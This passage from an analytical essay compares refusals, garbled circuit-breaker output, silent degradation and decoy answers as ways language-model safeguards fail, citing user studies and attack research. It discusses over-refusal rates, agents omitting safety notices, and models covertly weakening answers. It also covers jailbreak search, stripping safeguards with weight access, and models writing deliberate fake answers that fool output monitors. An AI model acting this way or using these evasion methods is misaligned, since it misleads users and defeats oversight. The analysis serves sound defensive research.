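which gives a k of about 28% for the steered model and 52% for the original. On this rough estimate, the steered model still had access to about half of what it had known. It wrote "I don't know" because of the added vector, and an operator who took those words at face value would have concluded that the facts were gone. A plain instruction to answer "I don't know" had a similar effect, with refusals every time and a score of 43.3% when the model had to choose.

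The reason a model states for refusing can help an operator sort refusals by subject, since a reply that mentions weapons probably followed a request about weapons. The stated reason is weaker evidence of what caused the refusal. To identify the cause, the operator needs a separate record of which intervention took effect.

Even if the stated reasons are unreliable, an operator might use refusals to find attacks, though most refusals can come from harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. As in the paper-boat test, the model refuses 60% of the attacks, responds to 35% with garbled output and fulfils 5%. It also refuses 2% of the harmless requests, some because they sound alarming and others because they are incomplete or beyond its abilities. That makes 600 refusals of attacks and 19,980 refusals of harmless requests, so about 3% of the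 refusals come from attacks.

That is still about 29 times the rate in all traffic, so refusals are a sensible place to start. But the 50 successful attacks aren't among the refusals, and an operator would have to find them through a connection to one, such as an earlier failed attempt from the same account.

### Garbled output as an alarm

Garbled output can be an even better alarm than a refusal if harmless requests rarely produce it. Suppose ordinary faults garble one harmless reply in 1,000. The service in the example would then have 350 garbled replies from attacks and 999 from faults, so 26% of garbled replies would come from attacks, compared with 3% of refusals. A reader can't learn anything about the request from garbled text, but software can search for it.

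This advantage depends on circuit breakers leaving harmless requests alone. If they also garbled the replies to 1% of those requests, the service would produce another 9,990 garbled replies, and the share from attacks would drop to about 3%. A rate of 1% is plausible, since with circuit breakers the share of harmless WildChat requests that Llama-3 failed to answer rose by four percentage points, though that figure combines refusals with garbled text. An alarm's value therefore depends mainly on how often harmless requests set it off, and a readable message can cause as many false alarms as an unreadable one.

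A coherent refusal shows that the model can still write, whereas garbled text, such as a string of repeated words, might come from a circuit breaker, a software bug, damaged weights or a temperature setting that is too high. Different people need to respond to these causes. A real fault may go unrepaired if the operator assumes that a safety intervention worked, and an engineer may spend hours looking for a bug during an ongoing attack if the operator assumes a fault.

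A server fault will probably affect unrelated requests at the same time, while a circuit breaker's garble should be concentrated in restricted subjects. Zou and colleagues' training also allows a more direct test, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and stores its changes in small added matrices. An operator could remove those matrices and rerun the request. If the original model answers fluently, the circuit breaker probably caused the garble, and if it breaks down too, something else did.

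This test may produce the harmful answer that the circuit breaker had blocked, so the operator would need to run it privately and discard the result. Random sampling can also change a reply from one run to the next, so one repetition isn't conclusive. A detector that reads the model's representations while the model writes would give the same information sooner.

### What a program does with each outcome

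An agent is a model that acts through other software, often for many steps without a person reading each one. Suppose the paper-boat model now controls a folding machine. It sends function calls such as fold(side="left", angle=90), and a program checks each call and runs the machine. Someone has tricked the agent into making a boat.

| What the program receives | What a simple program does | Likely problem |
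|---|---|---|
| A malformed call, such as fold(side="ner ner | Rejects it and asks the model again | The model gets another chance to comply |
| A valid call with a nonsensical value | Runs the machine | An action that nobody intended |
| A refusal in prose | Accepts it as the final answer, or rejects it as a malformed call | A blocked task looks finished, or starts again |
| A status code for a safety stop | Follows the rule written for that code | The program has no such rule |

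Programs retry for good reasons. A server may be busy, or the model may have left out a bracket, and a second attempt will often succeed. After a safety intervention, the same habit weakens the protection. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a valid forbidden call, and the program retries up to three times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

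The attacker gets the extra attempts without doing anything. At temperature zero, the model would probably repeat the same broken call, so the retries would cost money without adding much risk.

A refusal is better here only if the program can recognize it. Many programs require a reply in a fixed format, and "I can't help with folding paper boats" breaks that format just as "ner ner ner" does. A programmer could search the reply for refusal phrases, but this would have the same weaknesses as a keyword rule in a jailbreak test.

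When Zou and colleagues forced the model to call a function in their tests, it could put a refusal only inside the call. If the function sends an email, the model might write "I can't help with that" as the text of the message. A person would recognize this as a refusal, but the program would treat it as a valid call and send the message to whoever was supposed to receive the harmful email.

A status code solves this more directly because the program doesn't have to interpret prose. It can retry after a server fault, stop after a safety halt and record the two separately. But the programmer has to plan for the halt, especially since some services report it with the ordinary success code.

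Evaluation software has the same problem, since it also calls models automatically. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which presents a small model for Brazilian Portuguese, describes a test in which Claude scored the answers. For two of the six safety questions, the scoring request returned the stop reason "refusal" whatever the tested model had written, so the category average covered only four questions.

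The averages were correct, but the original tables didn't show how many scores each average included. The revised tables give that number and list the judge's refusals for each model. Entering a zero for each missing score would have been worse, because the tested models would have lost marks for the judge's refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* recommends recording the judge's refusals for every question in any test on sensitive subjects.

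### Whether anyone hears about the stop

A correct status code may still not reach the user. In a longer task, one agent often assigns work to others and then summarizes their results. If a safety system halts one of those agents, the lead agent may receive a clear notice but leave it out of the summary. The user then sees a finished report with an unexplained gap, which amounts to silent degradation even though the original stop was explicit.

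A developer can guard against this by having the software that runs the agents collect the safety notices and attach them to the final report. The user would then see them even if the leading agent's summary left them out.

Training could also make a model less likely to disclose that it has withheld something. For example, a team that wants to reduce over-refusal might penalize replies that contain phrases such as "I can't". The model could then learn to answer more harmless requests, as intended, or to leave out the same information without saying so. Both would lower the refusal count, so the team could also compare how complete the replies are before and after training.

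## What users make of refusals, broken text and silent failure

Harmless users receive most refusals, about 97% of them in the hypothetical service described earlier. What users see when a safeguard blocks a request therefore has to work mainly for people it should never have blocked.

Suppose a parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and a safeguard mistakes this for a question about making poison gas.

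| What the parent receives | What they can do next | What they may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | Explain why they are asking, or look elsewhere | That asking was improper |
| System notice | The same, or appeal if the notice offers a way | That they broke a rule |
| Garbled output | Try again, or report a fault | That the product is broken |
| Dodge | Ask again more pointedly | That the model misunderstood |
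| Silent degradation | Nothing, because they see no problem | That they now know what to avoid |
| Decoy answer | Nothing, for the same reason | That a false list is true |

A refusal or a notice shows the parent that repeating the question is probably pointless, so they can read the labels on the bottles instead. The company can also easily put an appeal link in a notice, because it writes the text itself. If the output is garbled, the parent may try again, which will often fail for the same reason, or report a bug that engineers won't find.

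Apart from a decoy, silent degradation could do the most harm here. The parent might read "Store cleaning products separately and keep the room ventilated", which is sound advice, but never learn that mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas. They would also stop looking, because they would think they had their answer.

### How people rate different refusals

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of refusal: a brief one without a reason, a factual one, one that diverted the user to something else, and an opinionated one. One study covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and another those ruled out by a policy. Participants found the brief refusal significantly more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

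*Let Them Down Easy!* measures such differences among 480 participants in the United States. Each person read eight requests, four with a harmless stated motive and four with a malicious one, and rated a reply the researchers had prepared for each. For example, a question about preventing network intrusions came from either a company's IT specialist or a hacker. Some participants saw full answers to the harmless requests and refusals of the malicious ones, and others saw the reverse.

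The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Type of reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
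| Refusal alone | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

Adding an explanation to a bare refusal raised its transparency rating by about 1.5 points and its satisfaction rating by about 0.8. But participants much preferred partial compliance, the deliberately vague reply that doesn't mention any limit. They rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal with an explanation.

The wording of the question explains that last result. Participants were asked how transparent the reply seemed about what it disclosed, and a reply with no visible gap can seem perfectly open. They did notice that partial compliance gave them less, scoring it 1.34 points below a full answer on how fully it met the request. But they could not tell from the reply whether the vagueness was deliberate.

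The researchers concluded that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones. For bare refusals, their regression points the other way. It subtracts 0.80 points of satisfaction whenever the reply doesn't suit the motive, which is always the case when a harmless person meets a refusal. The drop in satisfaction from a full answer to a bare refusal is therefore

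harmless motive: 3.14 + 0.80 = 3.94 points

malicious motive: 3.14 + 0.61 − 0.80 = 2.95 points

The sign changes in the second line because a full answer is the unsuitable reply to a malicious request. On these figures, an unexplained refusal loses the most goodwill among users whose requests are harmless.

Participants were playing a role and never had to use the information, so a vague answer had no consequences for them. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) instead studied people who had written their own prompts. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor reads replies from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch used a classifier to sort the replies in 49,938 of these comparisons.

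| Type of reply | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% |
| Ethical concern raised, then an attempt at the task | 38% |
| Refusal citing a technical limit | 16% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% |

Refusals on ethical grounds beat an ordinary answer only 4% of the time. Visitors judged them less harshly when the prompt was clearly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked. The second row suggests that people mind losing the help much more than hearing about a concern. The prompts behind each row differ, though, so the type of reply may not explain the whole gap. Chatbot Arena also shows a refusal next to another model's answer, which makes the refusal look worse than it would alone.

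None of these experiments included garbled text or measured how people felt about a vague reply once they knew it was vague on purpose.

### Clear refusals and camouflaged ones

People who use a model for months may come to prefer blunt refusals to vague replies. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user preferred blunt refusals because "they're easy to identify". She said a soft change of subject can feel gentler to newcomers, but for regular users "it's camouflaged" and makes it harder to work out what is going on.

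Her preference is the reverse of the ratings in *Let Them Down Easy!*, where participants saw each way of withholding an answer only once and had no chance to learn its stock phrases. The difference may mean that preferences change with experience, but Tang and colleagues interviewed only six users, too few to measure such a change. She also said that blunt refusals had made her feel ashamed.

Another user mentioned that alcohol tired him more now that he was older, and the model replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He felt it was no longer on his side, and he began to worry about what would happen to his information. He wanted the model to ask a question first, such as "It seems like you're saying x. Am I right?" A question would suit the parent with the cleaning products too, since one sentence of context would probably settle the matter. To ask one, the model must still be able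 to hold a conversation, which it can't do if the intervention garbles its output or ends the exchange with a notice.

### Liking a reply and trusting it appropriately

Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether users trust a model appropriately, which means relying on its good answers and doubting its bad ones. A user can be very happy with an answer they shouldn't rely on at all.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 people in the United States 18 general questions with prepared replies. In one group, nine replies were correct and nine were fluent but false. In the other groups, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals, given either without explanation or with a reason such as a lack of relevant information. The refusals were about missing knowledge and did not imply a moral judgement that participants could resent.

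Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals despite rating the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. That difference in perceived accuracy averaged only 0.82 points on a five-point scale, so participants weren't very good at spotting false answers. A weakened answer about cleaning products could easily go unnoticed too, although vagueness may be easier to spot than a false statement.

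Explanations helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that admitting its limits earns a model more trust for everything else it writes, a benefit that defenders of refusals sometimes hope for. Participants rated the remaining answers as no more accurate than those from a system that never refused. Overall ratings for warmth, competence, trust and usefulness were about the same in all five groups, so the refusals didn't damage the system's reputation either.

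The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so a developer who dropped refusals to please them would be giving false answers to the users least able to spot them.

The interviews by Tang and colleagues also show that users can dislike a refusal and still benefit from it. One man was angry when ChatGPT stopped a conversation and told him to seek help, but later decided that it had been right. Survey participants rated the short-term psychological effect of the refusals an average of 3.49 out of 7, and the long-term effect 4.07.

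This also matters for training, because developers use people's preferences to train models. Nahar and colleagues warn that if raters prefer a confident guess to an honest refusal, the model will learn to guess. By the same logic, ratings like those in *Let Them Down Easy!* would teach a model to hide its limits. Current scoring models don't all reward this, however. *Let Them Down Easy!* tested six of them, and they often scored partial compliance lowest among the ways of withholding an answer.

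### ChatGPT's nonsensical replies in 2024

Indirect evidence about garbled text comes from a fault in February 2024, when ChatGPT began sending some users nonsense. Protect AI's *Preventing LLM Meltdowns with LLM Guard*, a post by a security company, describes replies that mixed English and Spanish unintelligibly, became incoherent halfway through, or repeated one phrase until they stopped. OpenAI traced the problem to a change meant to improve the product. On certain graphics processor configurations, the change caused errors in the calculations that choose the next token, so the model kept picking slightly wrong words.

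From the outside, this looks very much like a circuit breaker. Protect AI's staff first suspected that training data was leaking into the replies, or that someone had misclassified the data. If security specialists guessed wrong, a parent asking about bleach is unlikely to work out that garbled text means the topic is restricted.

The comparison has limits. The fault affected many people at once, whatever they had asked, so users could compare screenshots, and some found it funny. OpenAI then published an explanation. Someone who trips a circuit breaker sees the nonsense alone, on one topic, and nobody announces a cause. But they can change the subject and find the model working normally, which users during the fault couldn't count on. Protect AI's account also contains no measurements of trust. The episode is good evidence that people read garbled text as a malfunction, but almost none about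 how long the damage lasts.

After the fault, Protect AI added to its software a scanner that can detect and block meaningless text. An operator could run such a scanner on a model with circuit breakers to keep garbled text from users. But the scanner would detect only that the text was incoherent, not that a safety intervention had caused it, so a notice based on the scanner alone would still leave the parent thinking that the product had failed.

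### The honesty argument

One can also argue for explicit refusals from what users are entitled to know, rather than what they like. Users who get a refusal know that the model withheld help, while users who get garbled output know only that something went wrong. Silent degradation gives users no sign of a problem and misleads them, because people ordinarily take a fluent answer to be an honest attempt. A decoy misleads them further because it contains false statements.

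Garbled output can reasonably be defended on the grounds that it makes no claim, so it isn't a lie, and that users know they haven't got an answer. But a developer who chooses it can predict that most people will blame a bug. The developer then benefits from a false belief that one sentence would correct, though this is less serious than passing off a weakened answer as a full one.

How much should hidden weakening worry someone who knows it exists? Suppose every deliberately weakened answer looks weak, and 5% of the rest look weak for ordinary reasons. If d is the share of answers that the developer weakens, then

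share of weak-looking answers that are deliberate = d / (d + 0.05(1 − d))

Anthropic estimated that its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 affected about 0.03% of traffic, which would make them the cause of 0.6% of the poor answers an average user sees. That user could reasonably ignore them. But such limits are concentrated on particular subjects. For a chip designer with 10% of requests in the restricted area, the share would be 69%, which is good reason to distrust any poor answer about their work. A low average rate therefore doesn't answer the objection, since the people affected are the ones who most need to know.

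A developer could disclose the practice in general terms and leave individual answers unmarked. Tang and colleagues found that both users and professionals wanted models to explain their limits before a conversation gets personal, so general disclosure has some value, but it doesn't tell anyone which answer to double-check. The disclosure in Fable 5's system card didn't satisfy Anthropic's critics. Anthropic later switched to visible limits, which suggests that a developer can usually meet the honesty objection without giving up the restriction, though attackers can then probe it.

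Explicit refusals can also be dishonest. The woman who disliked soft refusals praised the companion app Replika for saying "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic", because the message blamed the system and not her. If the real reason is a rule that the company has no plans to change, the message is kind but untrue. A model can be honest without giving every reason. "I can't help with this here" would be enough, as long as any reason the model adds is true.

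### Frequent and preachy refusals

Critics object that refusals also erode trust, particularly when they lecture. Current models' wording often invites this criticism. Li and colleagues found that 70% of the replies that withheld help gave ethical grounds, such as harm or illegality, while 23% gave no reason and only 6% cited the model's own rules. Refusing on ethical grounds faults the user's request instead of placing responsibility with the company that wrote the rules.

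OpenAI and Anthropic models have also nearly stopped apologizing when they refuse. Models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) analyzes the language of chatbot refusals and finds that even those that open with an apology tend to raise the stakes between chatbot and user.

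The tone of a refusal may do harm in some cases. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals to requests about suicide or self-harm described the request as wrong, although clinical guidance calls for a non-judgemental attitude. Expressions of concern can also backfire. When a user asked for violent instructions, one model suggested seeing a mental health professional, which Li and colleagues think could sound like a diagnosis. They analysed only the replies, so they can't say how often users felt judged.

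Most of this criticism is about how models refuse, and developers can address it without hiding anything. For example, a model could tell the parent, "I can't go into detail on toxic gases, but the warning labels list what not to mix, and a poison control line can answer questions." This reply admits the limit, accuses nobody and gives the parent something to do immediately. But the alternative has to be realistic. Several people told Tang and colleagues that stock advice to see a doctor or call a crisis line felt dismissive, and one avoided the crisis line because of worries about privacy.

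Better wording does little to help when refusals are frequent. Nahar and colleagues found that explanations lost most of their benefit when 22% of the replies were refusals, and some users are refused far more often. With circuit breakers, Llama-3 refused 38.5% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. A nurse or a crime novelist who asks such questions all day would probably stop reading even tactful explanations and switch to a model that refuses less.

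## What each outcome gives an attacker

Users mostly benefit from an explicit refusal or a clear notice. The argument for garbled output is that it gives attackers nothing harmful to extract and little guidance for another attempt, and that it doesn't depend on a single refusal they could remove.

### Whether anything harmful gets out

When a circuit breaker works fully, its output contains nothing usable, but the same is true of a refusal or a status code. If the safeguard reacts late, the user has already read the start of the answer, regardless of what comes next.

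The form of the output affects whether the model can return to the harmful answer. A model that refuses is still writing coherent text, so it can apologize and then give the harmful answer, as some models did with SafeDecoding. A model with disrupted representations is probably less likely to do this, because it has to continue from broken text. Garbled output may therefore be safer than a refusal the model writes itself, but it isn't safer than a halt, after which the model writes nothing.

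### How much a failed attempt reveals

A refusal can help an attacker by revealing what triggered it. If the paper-boat model replies "I can't give folding instructions, but I can discuss the history of paper boats", the attacker knows that asking for folding instructions caused the block. Garbled text doesn't reveal this, and neither does a short refusal such as "I can't help with this here", though the short refusal also leaves honest users without an explanation.

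Automated attacks may not need an explanation of why an attempt failed. If a program such as PAIR uses only its judge's verdict of success or failure, then a refusal, a notice and a garbled reply all give it the same information, that the attempt failed.

*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* argues that refusals help these programs. It tracks PAIR attacks that eventually got past a filter that refused suspicious prompts.

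| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of these attacks that had succeeded | 12% | 26% | 36% | 80% | 100% |

The last figure is 100% because the table leaves out attacks that never succeeded, so it doesn't show how often PAIR succeeds. The timing of the successes suggests that the prompts improved. If every attempt had the same chance of success, at least 20% of the successes would have come on the first attempt, and no later attempt would have added more than the one before it. But 12% came on the first and 44% on the fourth. The filter never returned garbled text in this experiment, though, and the prompts might have improved just as quickly if it had.

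Refusals can also help the defender. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) used refused prompts to train a small model that rewrites incoming prompts, so that the main model would also refuse slight variations of the refused ones. Under one kind of attack, a harm score based on Llama Guard fell from 0.67 without a defence to 0.40 with a fixed rewriter and 0.23 with one that kept learning.

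Kaneko and colleagues' system recognizes refusals by searching for 208 phrases. A garbled reply would contain none of them, so the system wouldn't learn from it. But the system would treat a wrongly refused harmless prompt as harmful, which could make similar mistakes more likely. Kaneko and colleagues mix in known harmless examples to limit this.

### Whether garbled text hides the safeguard

An attacker might mistake garbled output for a bug, but probably not for long. They can ask about something else, get a fluent reply and conclude that the subject caused the problem. If harmless requests rarely produce garbled text, garbling is a useful alarm for the operator, but the attacker can also infer from it that a safeguard fired.

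Some altered models can be detected even when their replies look normal. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell original models from ones with knowledge removed. It was more than 90% accurate even on questions unrelated to the removed knowledge, and the removal was easier to detect in larger models.

The traces were clearest in the models' internal activations, which a chat user can't see. Papernotes' summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* also gives results for detecting unlearning from text alone in models treated with RMU, the method that sends harmful representations to a fixed point. Detection accuracy on responses to unrelated general-knowledge questions was 96% for a model with 34 billion weights and 54% for one with 7 billion, compared with 50% for guessing.

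The study didn't test circuit breakers, though RMU is closely related to them. Detecting an alteration doesn't by itself let an attacker get around it. If a method garbles text, an attacker learns little from detection that the garbled text doesn't already show. Detection would be a bigger problem for a developer who relies on attackers not knowing that a safeguard exists.

### Whether an attacker can remove it

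Removing a refusal direction requires access to the model's internal computation. Garbling should in principle be harder to undo, because circuit breakers can push a harmful representation in any of thousands of directions. In the original tests, attackers who altered the protected models' representations rarely succeeded.

Later evidence is less favourable. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reports a 100% attack success rate against both of the 2024 circuit-breaker models tested, using a stronger test that assumed direct access to the model. Three models without circuit breakers did no better. Schwinn and Geisler consider this level of access unrealistic for closed models.

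The informal research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that someone with access to the model's internals could also remove most of RMU's garbling. Removing it recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. The rest was not recovered, so the training had done more than add noise that hid the knowledge.

Readable refusals can also be hard to remove. In tests by Xie and colleagues, DeepRefusal withstood the removal of a refusal direction far better than circuit breakers did. How easily an attacker can remove a safeguard seems to depend more on how the developer trained it than on whether its output makes sense.

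### Separating the output from the trigger

The main objection to the case for garbled output is that circuit breakers may be robust because of where they act rather than because they garble the output. Zou and colleagues point out that a model writes an answer in many steps and that an attack must keep influencing the model through all of them, so each step gives the safeguard another chance to stop the attack.

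The same would be true of a method that turned harmful representations into refusals. Their probe, which checked every token and returned a readable message, provided most of the circuit breaker's protection. This suggests much of the benefit comes from monitoring the whole answer. But the two differed in more than their output, so the comparison can't show how much garbling adds.

To isolate the effect of the output's form, researchers could use the same detector and threshold in every condition and interrupt the model at the same token. Depending on the condition, the software would then return a refusal, a bare notice, garbled text or a decoy. The researchers would randomly assign human and automated attackers to these conditions, give each attacker the same number of attempts and tell them which output to expect so that they could adapt.

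Experts would then judge how much usable harmful content each group obtained, since decoys and garbled text can mislead automated judges. If attackers got less from the garbled condition than from the bare notice, the difference would be due to the garbling itself. The closest existing comparison is between refusals and decoys.

### How ProAct writes a decoy

The decoy system in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* is called ProAct. In effect, it looks for replies that maximize

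score = A × (1 − H)

where A is 1 if the attacker's judge counts the reply as a success, and H is 1 if the reply really is harmful. A refusal scores 0 × 1 = 0, and a real harmful answer scores 1 × 0 = 0. Only a convincing decoy scores 1.

ProAct usually relies on the protected model to detect harmful intent. A judge model reads each reply and activates the system if the reply is a refusal. An operator can also add a filter that examines the whole conversation for the user's underlying aim. This filter takes several votes and reconsiders the request if they are close.

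Once the system activates, the judge passes a short description of the subject, such as "folding paper boats", to a second model. The second model doesn't see the original request, which makes it less likely to write real instructions by accident. It produces something that looks like an answer, often a string of emoji, Base64 or another code that supposedly contains the details.

A third model then judges whether the decoy looks harmful and specific enough. If it doesn't, the third model explains why, and the second model tries again until a decoy passes or it runs out of attempts. When the second model could choose any disguise, an average of 91% of its decoys passed this check. Separate judges rated a sample of decoys 4.80 and 4.52 out of 5 for how fully they seemed to comply.

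The table shows average attack success rates against GPT-4.1-mini across four sets of harmful requests. One attack searches for a single effective prompt, and the other uses a whole conversation.

| What triggers the block | Single prompt, refusal | Single prompt, decoy | Conversation, refusal | Conversation, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 87% | 35% | 91% | 30% |
| Its refusal or a filter on prompts | 55% | 20% | 66% | 30% |
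| Its refusal or a filter on answers | 46% | 37% | 15% | 1% |

Within each row, the trigger is essentially the same and only the output changes, so the results are good evidence that the form of the output can matter. But the benefit varied. On one set of requests, decoys reduced the conversational attack's success rate against Llama-3-8B only from 79% to 69%. The attacking programs also weren't designed to expect decoys.

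In tests across six models and four attacks, an average of 69% of successful defences came from an attacker's judge accepting a decoy and ending the search. ProAct adds only about 374 input tokens and 3 output tokens to each harmless request, but about 1,476 and 814 to each attack.

### When the attacker expects a decoy

With refusals, a filter has to catch every attempt in a long search. With decoys, it may need to catch only one. Suppose it detects each attempt with probability d, and the attacker recognizes a share r of the decoys and keeps trying after those. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting a real harmful answer within n attempts is

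(1 − d) × [1 + dr + (dr)² + … + (dr)ⁿ⁻¹]

If the filter catches 90% of attempts and the attacker can make ten, the results are:

| Decoys recognized | Chance of a real harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 19% | 12% |
| 97% | 58% |
| All | 65% |

A decoy that the attacker always recognizes is no better than a refusal. The two middle values come from computer security, where defenders set up decoy systems called honeypots. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI agent identified 97% of honeypots when its prompt described what to look for, and 19% otherwise. Fake answers may be easier or harder to recognize than fake computers, but the test shows how much it can help an attacker to be told what to look for.

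Decoys can still slow down an attacker who knows about them. In the same example, nine out of ten apparent successes would be fake, and someone who doesn't know the subject might have to try the instructions to find out which ones are real. The attacker also can't rely on any automated judge that decoys can fool.

*HoneyTrap* claims that its defence, built from several cooperating models, withstands "adaptive" attackers, but the test used single elaborate prompts instead of long conversations. The attackers didn't know about the decoys or change how they judged replies. On GPT-4, real attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time against HoneyTrap and 11.8% against the best alternative defence.

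*HoneyTrap* also reports a "mislead success rate" of 59% on GPT-4. This is the share of conversations in which a judge model rated at least one reply deceptive. It doesn't measure how often attackers believed those replies.

### What decoys cost everyone else

ProAct treats a refusal as a sign of an attack, so when the model would have wrongly refused a harmless user, that user gets a decoy instead. The parent asking about cleaning products might get a string of symbols and a claim that it contains the answer. They would probably notice that something was wrong, but a fluent, false list of which products are safe to mix would be much more dangerous.

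ProAct's tests don't measure this risk. Scores didn't change on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions on matters such as format and word count, but such requests rarely cause refusals, so they would rarely activate ProAct. *HoneyTrap* gives helpfulness scores for harmless conversations, but its main results don't include scores for the same models without the defence.

Some models write decoys without a separate system. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains deliberate errors. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, and these fooled every output-based monitor tested. Probes on the models' internal activations could detect them reliably.

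A developer who reads only the replies may therefore overestimate how often attacks succeed, or dismiss a real failure as a decoy. ProAct's software can log its own decoys, but the operator needs something like a probe to detect one that the model writes unprompted. According to Papernotes' summary of the study, the researchers also warn that lying could spread to other subjects.

In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) aim to change how a model fails under attack. In their example of a decoy, the model cheerfully agrees to explain how to write hate mail, then recommends invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Limiting decoys to attacks that have already got past a refusal would protect more users with harmless requests from such nonsense answers.

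A person would see through this immediately, but an automated judge might not. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of training made harmful failures less frequent and reduced their real-world impact. If the model still refuses ordinary requests openly, a parent blocked by mistake would usually see a refusal.

A decoy has to be safe to follow. False instructions for folding a paper boat are harmless, but a wrong step in a chemical procedure could injure the person who tries it or someone nearby. An unreadable code or an obvious absurdity is safer than a subtle technical error, but a person can more easily recognize it as a decoy.

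### Three kinds of attacker

The value of each output form depends on the attacker's access.

| Attacker | Refusal or notice | Garbled output | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person using a chat | Shows that the attempt failed, and perhaps why | Shows that something failed | May pass for an answer if the person can't check it |
| A program making many queries | Counts as a failure | Usually counts as a failure | Ends the search if it fools the program's judge |
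| Someone with the weights | May be removable if the model writes it | May be removable | Doesn't appear if separate software writes it |

An attacker typing into a chat can make few attempts, so a detailed explanation may help them more than it helps a program. They can also recognize an obvious decoy that would fool an automated judge. A short refusal reveals little more to this attacker than garbled text does, and it is much clearer to honest users.

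The case for decoys is strongest against a program that makes many queries, but an operator can also limit attempts openly. In the earlier example, an attacker with ten attempts has a 65% chance of success against refusals. If the operator closes the account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to 27%. This limit gives nobody a false answer, though attackers can open new accounts, and harmless users who trigger repeated false alarms would need a way to appeal.

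Someone with the weights can run the model without the surrounding software, including detectors that halt output, notices and ProAct's decoys. Only changes to the model itself remain, and further training can undo some of those. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* found that models can appear to have forgotten information even though a small amount of fine-tuning restores their original behaviour.

Even if the information is gone, the attacker may be able to work out what the developer removed, as Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*. Against this attacker, how much harmful knowledge remains in the weights matters more than whether the model refuses or writes nonsense.
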